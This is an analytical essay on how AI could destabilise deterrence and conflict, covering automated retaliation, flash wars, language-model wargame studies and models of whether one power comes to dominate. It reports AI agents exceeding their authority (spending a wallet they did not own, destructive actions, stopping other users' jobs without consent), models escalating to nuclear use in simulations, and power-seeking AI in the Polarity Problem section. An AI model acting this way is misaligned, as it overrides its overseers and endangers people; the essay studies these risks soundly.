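A cyberattack on the communications between leaders and their weapons seems more plausible to them. It might only delay retaliation, but that could give the attacker enough time to destroy the remaining launchers. However, the attacker could not test it on the real network without risking nuclear war. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike.

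Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that money has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. Much of the cost of satellites and missiles comes from paying engineers, lawyers and managers, whose work AI could do. Large numbers of radar satellites could then look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, which avoids having to see through water. Satellites with lasers could search below the surface in clear weather. Pimpale admits that either method would detect a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

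Cheaper missile defense would also let an attacker miss a few targets, because it could intercept the surviving missiles. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it could target only 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. One submarine could overwhelm this defense many times over. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in space affordable.

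The two sides disagree mainly about how certain of success an attacker would have to be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think leaders would want near-certainty, since even if only 5% of Russia's or China's arsenal survived, it could do terrible damage. Pimpale replies in effect that a good enough defense could stop that 5%. But nobody could test this combination of satellites, drones and interceptors against a real enemy beforehand, and all of it would have to work on the same day. History also suggests that leaders hesitate. According to Pimpale, a secret study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack, even though it could also track nearly all Soviet missile submarines at the time.

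Equal access to AI weakens Pimpale's case considerably. In one of the article's examples, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If only the defender against missiles has advanced AI, the interceptor's cost might fall to $100,000, and building more interceptors becomes worthwhile. If both sides have the same AI and both costs fall by nine tenths, the missile costs $100,000 and the interceptor costs $1 million, which is still ten times as much.

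Equal advances in sensing may not cancel out. If AI made submarines easy to find, two equal rivals would both lose their safest means of retaliation, and each would have more reason to strike first. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt, since rapid improvement could leave them temporarily vulnerable. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces needed for a first strike. A rival that noticed could add decoys and tunnels sooner, but Pimpale suggests that the attacker might disguise its weapons, for instance as data centers in space.

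Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous long before anyone achieved it. Pimpale expects that fear to lead states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. This protects missiles in silos but leaves little time to discover a false alarm, and several false alarms have already happened. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a response. A government that no longer trusted its submarines to survive might therefore let machines make more of that decision.

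## Conflict at machine speed among many holders

A government that automates more of the decision to retaliate may be able to answer a surprise attack in time, but it also risks a war that nobody chose. A deliberate first strike requires someone to conclude that attacking is worthwhile, but when automated systems face each other, a fault or misunderstanding could lead to fighting before anyone has considered whether to attack.

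### How speed can start a war

If an attack can do its damage within seconds, a person who stops to check whether an alarm is real may respond too late. Holders therefore have a reason to authorize a response in advance, by writing rules that a machine applies without human approval. They write these rules for the attacks they foresee, but a malfunction they didn't foresee may trigger the response. If a rival has also automated its response, each system may treat the other's reaction as a new attack.

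*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders who want to look tough during negotiations tighten their defense policies and program them into huge drone fleets. One side violates a boundary, the automatic response violates a more serious one, and the escalation ends in a world war. The scenario is only a story, and it depends on each response being more serious than the last.

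Suppose each side responds to every hostile act with one 20% smaller. The exchange soon dies out, and all the acts together add up to five times the first. If each response is 20% larger instead, the twentieth is 38 times the size of the original act. At one response a day, leaders have almost three weeks to notice and change the rules before that point, but at one a second they have 20 seconds. A faster exchange leaves people less time to scale back the responses, even though speed itself doesn't make them larger.

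Adding holders can make a stable situation unstable. Suppose every other holder answers each hostile act, no matter who the target was, with an act one-fifth as large. With two holders, total hostility falls by 80% at each step. With ten, nine holders respond to each act, so total hostility grows by 80% at each step. Hostility grows whenever there are more than six holders. If holders answered only acts aimed at themselves, and only against the sender, adding more holders would not have this effect.

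### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have already caused a crisis that none of their owners wanted. On May 6, 2010, a trader who wanted to protect an investment against a fall in prices set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of an index of American shares. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post about the official investigation. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

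The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 2,700 in the next. If high-speed traders then doubled the volume by reselling contracts to one another, the program would sell 5,400, even if no new investor wanted to buy.

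FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. The program and other investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000 in total, while investors who wanted to buy took only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the rest. The number of shares people were offering to buy in a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of its level that morning.

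At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The program that had started the selloff kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the day's market losses at about $1 trillion.

The selling program had followed its instructions, so better-made software would not have prevented the crash. Regulators instead added more automatic halts. CNN's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

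### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, warned in *Foreign Policy* that interacting military systems could produce a "flash war". In an excerpt published by his research center, CNAS (2018), he notes that markets have circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He later told 80,000 Hours that militaries may have to speed up to keep pace with one another. According to a summary of the interview, he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyberwarfare, where software can act without waiting for fuel or troops.

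War looks more dangerous than this analogy with trading suggests, because rival armies have no common operator that could halt the fighting, and neither do hackers attacking each other across borders. Every E-mini order passed through one exchange, which could stop all of them at once, and traders accepted its authority because they wanted to keep trading there. Deaths from a mistaken attack are also permanent, unlike a price drop that can reverse in minutes.

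Other differences between markets and armies are more reassuring, and suggest that flash wars might be much rarer than flash crashes, though also harder to foresee. Trading programs are built to interact all day, whereas rival weapons can go years without encountering each other. An army also doesn't lose money every second it waits, so it can keep its most destructive weapons off any automatic trigger. But infrequent contact leaves fewer chances to discover problems in advance. An exchange can study millions of past trades, while two armies that keep their rules of response secret cannot test how those rules would interact.

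### More holders, more false alarms

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of holders. With n holders there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that each pair has one serious false alarm every 10,000 years:

| Holders | Pairs | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | one in 10,000 years |
| 10 | 45 | one in about 220 years |
| 100 | 4,950 | one in about 2 years |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 50 a year |

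Two governments could reasonably ignore the risk of an event expected once in 10,000 years. If the same rate applied to each pair among a thousand holders, such an event would happen about once a week. But the rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on several other assumptions.

The table's most important assumption is that every holder has automated defenses that could react to every other holder. If each of the thousand holders could react to only ten others, there would be 5,000 pairs and one false alarm every two years. A false alarm also might not lead to a fight. If people or safeguards caught 99% of false alarms, 50 a year would produce one fight every two years. Most of these fights would be small, since a mistaken clash between two companies might only take a website offline.

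The rate of conflict between each pair of holders might change too. Systems that interact thousands of times a day have more chances to misread each other than governments that exchange a few messages a week. Better sensors could instead lower the rate.

The average of 50 alarms a year holds even if the alarms are not independent, but they may then be spread less evenly over time. If all the holders run the same model, one fault could set off many alarms at once. Instead of 50 every year, there might be none for nine years and then 500 in a day, more than anyone could investigate.

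Copies of a model often behave alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose between two options. One model, Haiku, chose the same option every time. Giving each agent a different number helped agents running another model, Sol, spread out, and the average number of tasks completed rose from 6.00 to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.12. Small differences between copies may therefore prevent some simultaneous mistakes, though they did not help Haiku.

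### Language models in simulated crises

Whether an alarm leads to fighting depends partly on how AI systems respond to it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national leaders. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (described in Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Rivera's team ran each simulation ten times.

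All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the two weeks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It also cites a 2025 study that found similar results with 12 newer models.

Elbaum and Panter then tested whether simple changes would reduce escalation in a similar game with one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting took fewer than 50 extra words and cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging for an army that writes its instructions carefully, but with many holders, each writes its own instructions,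 and some will not ask the model to consider de-escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play longer crises against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

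Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. On Payne's scale, 450 marks the first tactical nuclear use and 1,000 an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without the opponent's knowledge. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated GPT-5.2's choice.

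Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. There were only twenty-one games, and those with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadlines set a final turn and did not limit thinking time, so the games are better evidence of how models act when they have no later chance to recover than of how speed affects them.

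A simpler experiment found the same effect. In Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, copies of one of four models chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Each version of the game ran 80 times:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 42.5% |
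| Two agents who know which round is last | 100% |

Some of the increase with three agents would happen even if a larger group gave no agent a new reason to attack, because one more agent could attack. If each agent independently attacks 41% of the time, war breaks out in 65% of games with two agents and 79% of games with three. But this cannot explain the results for Anthropic's Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic two-agent game and went to war in 30% of the three-agent games.

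The rules also favored war. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, whereas in Schelling's example both sides do best if neither attacks. Nearly all the two-agent wars began in the first round, before either agent had learned anything about the other.

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2%.

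This is closer to Payne's 95% than it looks. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios and from each side's moves provoking the other, which a single question leaves out.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models one final decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation, and Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

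These studies are good evidence against giving a model authority on the basis of a few calm test runs, since the same model can behave very differently when the wording or the time limit changes. They don't give a usable probability of war, because they have no human players for comparison and all the models in them were out of date by late 2026.

### When agents work in groups

A holder may divide its defense among many agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program could not both catch nearly all the cases and stay within budget, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage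 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or fix the problem after noticing it. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

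On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, so success on one task does not show that a team will be safe on another. Neither task involved conflict, but a cyber defense team could fail in the same way if one agent detected intrusions, another blocked them and a third struck back, while none checked whether the whole response made sense.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. With the shared computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent.

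Larger groups often failed by doing nothing. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In a military crisis, inaction might be safer than a hasty response. GPT and Qwen agents, however, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups usually did better when agents intervened this way, but a rival that lost computing power like this could easily see it as an attack.

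### What an unauthorized action reveals

During 2026, AI agents took actions on outside systems that nobody had authorized. An OpenAI research agent, for example, spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite an experiment lasting several weeks in which agents took destructive actions on the systems they were using. So even a victim who correctly traces an intrusion to a holder's agent can no longer conclude that the holder ordered it.

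This can prevent a mistaken war. In an earlier example, finding an intruder raised a defender's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to 60%. That is reasonable if intrusions are 13.5 times as likely when a rival is planning an attack as when it is not. If stray agents made intrusions so common in peacetime that they were only twice as likely before an attack, the same discovery would raise the estimate only to 18%.

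But a real attacker could also claim that its agent had malfunctioned. Accepting this excuse invites more attacks, but a victim who rejects it may retaliate for an accident. An owner can make an honest explanation more believable by reporting the accident before the victim finds it, stopping the agent and handing over its records. A company or a government can do this fairly easily, but an anonymous user of an open-weight model would have to reveal who they are to do so.

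### Ways to slow a crisis

Holders can let machines block an attack immediately but delay any counterattack by an hour. The delay does little harm if the means of retaliation would survive that hour, as a large state's probably would. A small company with one data center has more to lose by waiting. A holder's delay also benefits its rivals more than itself, so each holder would like the others to wait while it stays ready to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation, so rivals could not easily check a promise to wait.

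Requiring human approval gives someone a chance to notice a false alarm. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI may still shape the advice those people receive. Human approval is harder to maintain for cyberattacks, which are smaller and far more frequent. An officer who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 in an eight-hour shift. If AI agents propose a thousand responses during that shift, the officer must ignore most of them or approve them without much thought. Many small holders would have nobody on duty at night to review proposed responses.

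A hotline lets one rival explain an accident before the other responds. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a similar line in October, modeled on the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow. The presidents' channel was still a plan on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

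Chupilkin's games suggest that such a line could prevent some wars, but might help less when one side wants to attack anyway. Messages reduced the share of games that ended in war, and one GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side attack without announcing it a round ahead. Of the wars that still happened, 79% had only one attacker, compared with 48% when the agents could not communicate. Talking seems to have helped most when both sides might otherwise have attacked.

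A thousand holders would need 499,500 hotlines to connect every pair. A central switchboard would need only a thousand lines, but every holder would have to trust whoever ran it. A hotline also works only if someone answers and knows what to say, which is why *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Two governments can develop that habit more easily than a thousand holders who may not know each other's names.

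An agreed halt would be the closest equivalent to the exchange's five-second pause. Holders could promise in advance that their systems would stop attacking for an hour if fighting passed a certain level. If each holder independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them did would be 98% for two holders, 90% for ten and about 0.004% for a thousand. A halt could still work if the few holders who kept fighting did little damage, but it would fail if automated systems treated every remaining attack as a reason to resume.

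Cloud companies could enforce a halt on the computers they rent out, much as an exchange halts trading, but they couldn't stop copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

### When fast defense calms a crisis

Faster analysis can also make war less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI may improve detection and analysis, even though some uses of automation leave less time to verify what has happened. By Pimpale's estimates, a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive before leaders had finished assessing the attack. If software could reliably speed up that assessment, they might have a few minutes left to question the alarm, as long as they didn't use the time saved to respond sooner.

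Fast defenses can also stop an exchange from growing. Suppose again that each side answers with an attack 20% larger than the one it suffered, but now measures the attack it suffered only by the damage done. If automatic defenses block a third of each attack, each answer is 80% as large as the attack before it, and the exchange dies out. This works only if systems respond to damage and don't retaliate for blocked intrusions.

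The flash crash supports this case, because an automatic safeguard stopped the selling faster than any official could have. The safeguard was safe to automate because it only paused trading, and a mistaken pause would have lasted only five seconds. Isolating an infected computer or restoring a backup is similarly safe, since it harms nobody outside the holder's network and the holder can reverse it. An automatic counterattack can harm outsiders in ways the holder cannot reverse.

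Even a purely defensive step can alarm a rival. A holder that suddenly disconnects its most important computers might be protecting them from an intruder, or it might be planning an attack and expecting retaliation. Disconnecting them routinely, even after small alarms, would make rivals less likely to mistake defense for preparation to attack, because they would have seen it happen many times without an attack following.

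## Whether repeated wars leave one victor

Powers with equal AI capabilities could fight often without any of them conquering the rest. The pessimistic argument depends on two claims, that an advantage for attack brings war and that war continues until one power is left. The second claim needs separate support. Two villages that can easily steal each other's sheep may raid each other for generations, because each can take back what it lost. One village will end up with all the sheep only if each successful raid makes it stronger in the next.

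An advantage for attack can even make a single victor less likely, because a conqueror will find it hard to defend what it has taken.

There is a little historical evidence that the frequency of war and the number of strong powers can vary separately. The political scientist Ted Hopf compared European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. In Fearon's summary, the number of leading powers changed but wars remained about equally frequent. Hopf attributes this to an offense-defense balance that hardly changed, so the comparison can't show what a shift toward offense would have done.

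### When a small lead grows

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modeled rivals who seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He meant the model to cover cases such as international struggles over resources, gang wars in Chicago during Prohibition, and elephant seals fighting over mates. Each contestant divides its resources between producing and fighting. Fighting wins a larger share of the available resources, but only production provides an income.

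Hirshleifer found that such an anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Decisiveness, the exponent r in the contest success function, must be low enough (below 1 in this model) that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. Contestants' incomes must also stay above the minimum they need to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", a formless state in which nobody holds resources securely.

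The two conditions are connected. In a simple version of the model with N equal contestants, each spends this share of its resources on fighting:

f = r(N − 1) / (N − r)

When r = 0.5, two contestants each spend a third of their resources on fighting, and a hundred contestants each spend half. When r = 0.9, the shares rise to 82% for two contestants and 90% for a hundred. At r = 1, the formula gives 100% for any number of contestants, so nobody produces anything. If each contestant needs 15% of its resources to survive, two can coexist at r = 0.9 because each has 18% left, but ten cannot because each has only 11% left. Larger groups are therefore harder to sustain than pairs, even if every new contestant brings its own resources.

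A repeated contest without the production side shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose that two sides fight over everything in each round, and that the ratio of their new shares is the ratio of their old shares raised to the power r. One side starts with 55% and the other with 45%. The larger side's share then develops like this:

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
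| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96% |

Attacking gives neither side an advantage in any of these columns. A small lead grows into near-total control when r = 2 because each round's winnings make the leader more than strong enough to repeat the gain in the next round.

The table shows averages and leaves out luck, which can produce a single victor even without high decisiveness. Suppose that two countries have ten provinces each and fight over one province at a time. The winner keeps the province, and each war is a coin toss no matter how many provinces each side has. One country will eventually lose everything, after 100 wars on average. This happens sooner if having more provinces also improves a country's odds. So a low r preserves the balance only if something pulls the leader back. In the table, this happens because each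 round divides everything again instead of leaving past conquests in place.

### Simulated states

Computer simulations extend this reasoning to many states on a map. Political scientists have built them since 1977, when Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka placed states on a hexagonal grid. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll later developed this design.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated wars among 50 states that divide a square map of 900 provinces. In each step, every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces. It then works out its chance of defeating each neighbor and attacks the one it is most likely to beat, if that chance is above 50%. A state at war with several neighbors must divide its resources among them. The side with more resources at the front usually wins, and the winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces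 become independent if an enemy captures their capital or cuts them off from it.

Johnson and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, ending each run when no state had fought for 50 steps or only one state was left. Most runs ended with one state. A state that grew early had more resources for its next war and left its rivals with fewer.

Johnson and colleagues designed the simulation to study overconfidence. The states that came to dominate usually overestimated their own strength, by about fourfold in one typical run. Most such states attacked too often and were destroyed, but a few won several wars in a row and became too large to stop. The researchers compare attacking often to buying more lottery tickets. The result is disturbing for a world with many holders of AI, because a few of them are bound to be reckless, and the survivor of a long series of wars might well be one of those few.

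However, the rules make conquest easier than it usually is. States attack whenever they expect better than even odds, without considering what a war would cost. Several often attack the same weak neighbor without coordinating, but states can't form defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge could protect the weak. Conquered provinces can't choose to secede. Aggressors have also done worse in real wars. Johnson and colleagues report that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945.

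In the models in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (Cederman, 1997), fierce competition can leave one dominant state instead of a balance of power. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) models how wars spread without alliances. A shift in the offense-defense balance makes one conquest possible, which strengthens the conqueror, weakens the loser, and creates new opportunities or dangers for their neighbors. The fighting spreads until deterrence stops it or the conqueror can't extend its control any further.

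Cederman compares these chains to avalanches on a sandpile, where one more grain usually moves almost nothing but occasionally brings down a whole slope. Real conflicts show a similar pattern. The physicist Lewis Richardson counted 188 conflicts between 1820 and 1945 with about a thousand deaths each, 63 with about ten thousand, and only two, the world wars, with about ten million. If AI shifted the balance toward attack, a model like this would predict many small conquests and a slight chance of an enormous one, but it couldn't predict which shift would start the enormous one.

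Simulations with different rules need not end in lasting domination. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulates 3,000 years, starting with a few small farming states in 1500 BCE. Its empires annex their neighbors, but they can also collapse and split into new states. In *Hierarchy and War*, by van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, war creates hierarchies among states, which affect later wars. The states begin to balance against one another, although nobody programmed them to. A simulation's ending therefore depends heavily on what its designers allow losers to do, and what losers can do is also what matters most for AI.

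### How often one power has won

Many scholars have believed that when a state threatens to dominate its region, the others unite against it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that nearly all the evidence for this comes from modern Europe. They and their contributors studied eight other cases, including the Assyrian Empire, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

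Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why other states fail to unite against a conqueror. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state, so each would like its neighbors to do the fighting. Some states join the conqueror for a share of the spoils, and weak ones submit because resistance looks hopeless. States also disagree about whom to fear, and uniting against the current leading state may help another take its place.

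The clearest case of one state absorbing the rest is ancient China, where Qin finished conquering its rivals in 221 BCE. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, stresses that an ambitious state can exploit its opponents' divisions by offering some of them a reason to stand aside. She has also compared Qin with early modern Europe. Qin's reforms let it draw soldiers and taxes from its own population, while European rulers long relied on mercenaries and loans, which weakened them as they fought. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after this victory, but the old balance did not return, because another dynasty soon reunited most of the country.

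This history is evidence against assuming that a balance will restore itself, but it is weaker evidence that wars continue until one power is left. Kaufman and colleagues use "hegemony" to mean control over other states' foreign policy, and they count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Rome won by that standard, although it never conquered Parthia or most of the German tribes. A dominant holder of AI might likewise dictate what other holders may do while leaving them their computers.

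Kaufman and colleagues also discuss the political scientist Robert Gilpin's explanation of why empires kept growing. In farming societies, wealth and power came from land, so a state that conquered land became stronger. Better transport and communications made distant conquests easier to hold. The ancient record is therefore a good guide to AI only if AI conquests also leave the winner stronger.

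### Attack time, defense time and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether control would end up with one very powerful AI system or several. Their model is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but its logic also applies to people who use AI.

The model depends on three lengths of time. Attack time is how long a system needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and defense time is how long it needs to prepare a defense. Lag is how far the second system is behind the first. An attack permanently disables any target without a defense, and a completed defense always works. The leader therefore ends up alone if:

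attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes three. A rival 15 days behind has its defense ready on day 18 and survives. A rival 60 days behind is not ready until day 63, and the leader has disabled it by then.

Lag also affects whether equal improvements cancel out. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 150 days to prepare, a defense takes 75, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The follower's defense is ready on day 126, in time to survive. If more resources let both sides work 50% faster, the attack takes 100 days and the defense takes 50. The follower's defense is then ready on day 101, one day too late, because the extra speed shortened everything except the lag. If both sides had started on the same day, the speed-up would not have changed which was ready first.

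This is an argument for releasing models to everyone at once. In 2026, the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and an open model needed as little as 12 hours to build a working attack on Firefox. Permanently disabling a rival takes far more than breaking into a browser, so building an attack that does so could take much longer, or no such attack may exist. If it did take only 12 hours, a leader four to seven months ahead would win easily in the theoretical model.

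More systems make it harder for any one of them to win, because it has to beat every rival's defense. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance against each of 99 rivals, its chance of defeating all of them would be about 0.6%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that systems with different weaknesses are harder to defeat together. As with a single holder's data centers, a shared flaw would remove much of this protection. A 5% chance that all 99 rivals shared a flaw that let the attacker defeat them would raise its overall chance to between 5% and 6%.

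They also expect a system to be more cautious when it does not know whether it is ahead. If it spends its time preparing an attack, it might lose to a faster rival, so it does better to build a defense. In Schelling's example, fear of attack instead made each side readier to strike, because the opponents could only wait or attack. These systems can also build a defense that will protect them forever. Holders whose defenses need constant repair are closer to the opponents in Schelling's example.

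*The Polarity Problem* considers only one round, so an early victory can't help the attacker win later ones. The authors leave longer contests to future work, but a simple extension shows how much this help could matter. Suppose one of a hundred equal holders attacks the others in turn. Each attack takes 20 days, and the others need 70 days to complete their defenses. If the attacker can't use captured computers, it defeats three rivals before the rest are safe. If it can use them, and doubling its computing power halves the time an attack takes, it defeats 18.

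If the others needed 104 days instead of 70, the attacker would defeat all 99 if it used captured computers, but still only five if it didn't. Whether one holder could conquer everyone may therefore depend more on how much its first victory strengthens it than on how easily it wins that victory.

### Whether AI conquests add up

Computing power is the captured resource most likely to make a victor stronger. A holder that captures a data center can run more agents there or use the chips to improve its own model. However, if the intruder controls the center only through the internet, the owner can still cut the power and may notice the unauthorized use. To keep the center, the intruder would probably need soldiers or a government on its side. The contest would then become an ordinary war over territory, where Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders. The losing side could also destroy the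 chips before giving them up.

A stolen copy of a model's weights adds much less. The victim still has the original, so the theft strengthens the thief without weakening the victim. If both already use the same open-weight model, the thief gains nothing. Stealing a rival's private improvements can let the thief catch up, but this makes holders more equal unless the thief was already ahead.

Stolen money can strengthen an attacker for later wars because it can buy computing power. The $6 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026 would buy a great deal, if they could find a seller willing to accept the money. Similarly, an army that captures a farm can feed itself from the harvest as it advances. But an attack that reveals the flaw it relied on leaves the attacker with one fewer weapon for the next war.

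Damage to computers is often temporary too. In the repeated contest with r = 2, each war squares the ratio between the two sides' shares. Suppose the loser then rebuilds until the ratio falls to its square root, so that a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1. This recovery exactly cancels the effect of the war, so a lead of 55 to 45 returns to 55 to 45 after every war. If the loser recovers more slowly than this, the leader pulls ahead, and if it recovers faster, the two sides drift back toward equality.

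How fast a victim recovers depends on what it has lost. A company with good backups may be running again within days, but one that has lost its data center may need years to replace it, and a bankrupt company may never recover. That possibility makes a run of conquests more plausible among small holders than among states, although the police and courts give small holders some protection that states lack.

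The most dangerous way for gains to add up is through AI research. If a holder with twice the computing power could also improve its model twice as fast, each captured data center would increase both the number and quality of its agents. Its lead could then grow between wars as well as during them. But a holder could gain the same advantage by buying chips, without risking a war, so this is mainly a reason to watch how unequal holders' computing power becomes.

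If attacks took few resources but nobody could keep what they captured, the result might be closer to Hirshleifer's amorphy than to rule by one victor. Holders would have little reason to build anything that others could easily ruin, and nobody would be strong enough to impose order. The pessimistic argument leaves out this outcome, which could be about as bad for most people as rule by one victor.

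### Allies, losses and newcomers

An alliance can stop a leader that would defeat its opponents one at a time. Suppose that one holder has 28% of all resources, nine others have 8% each, and r = 2. The leader has a 92% chance of beating any one of them alone, but a 58% chance against an alliance of three, 43% against four, and 13% against all nine. The alliance therefore needs at least four members, but not all nine, to be more likely than not to win.

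Allies give up less when they help one another against a cyberattacker than when they send troops. A state that sends its army abroad has to do without it at home, while a holder that finds a flaw can send the fix to every ally and still use it itself. This reduces the temptation to leave the work to others, which Kaufman and colleagues blame for many failed alliances. However, an ally who leaked the fix would show attackers where the flaw is. Holders would also struggle to agree on whom to resist if they couldn't see how much computing power each one had.

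Distance also matters less online. Kaufman and colleagues explain that a rising power's neighbors usually resist it first, because they are in the most danger and don't have to send their forces far. On the internet, every holder is in effect a neighbor. More of them would have a reason to resist, but distance would protect none of them.

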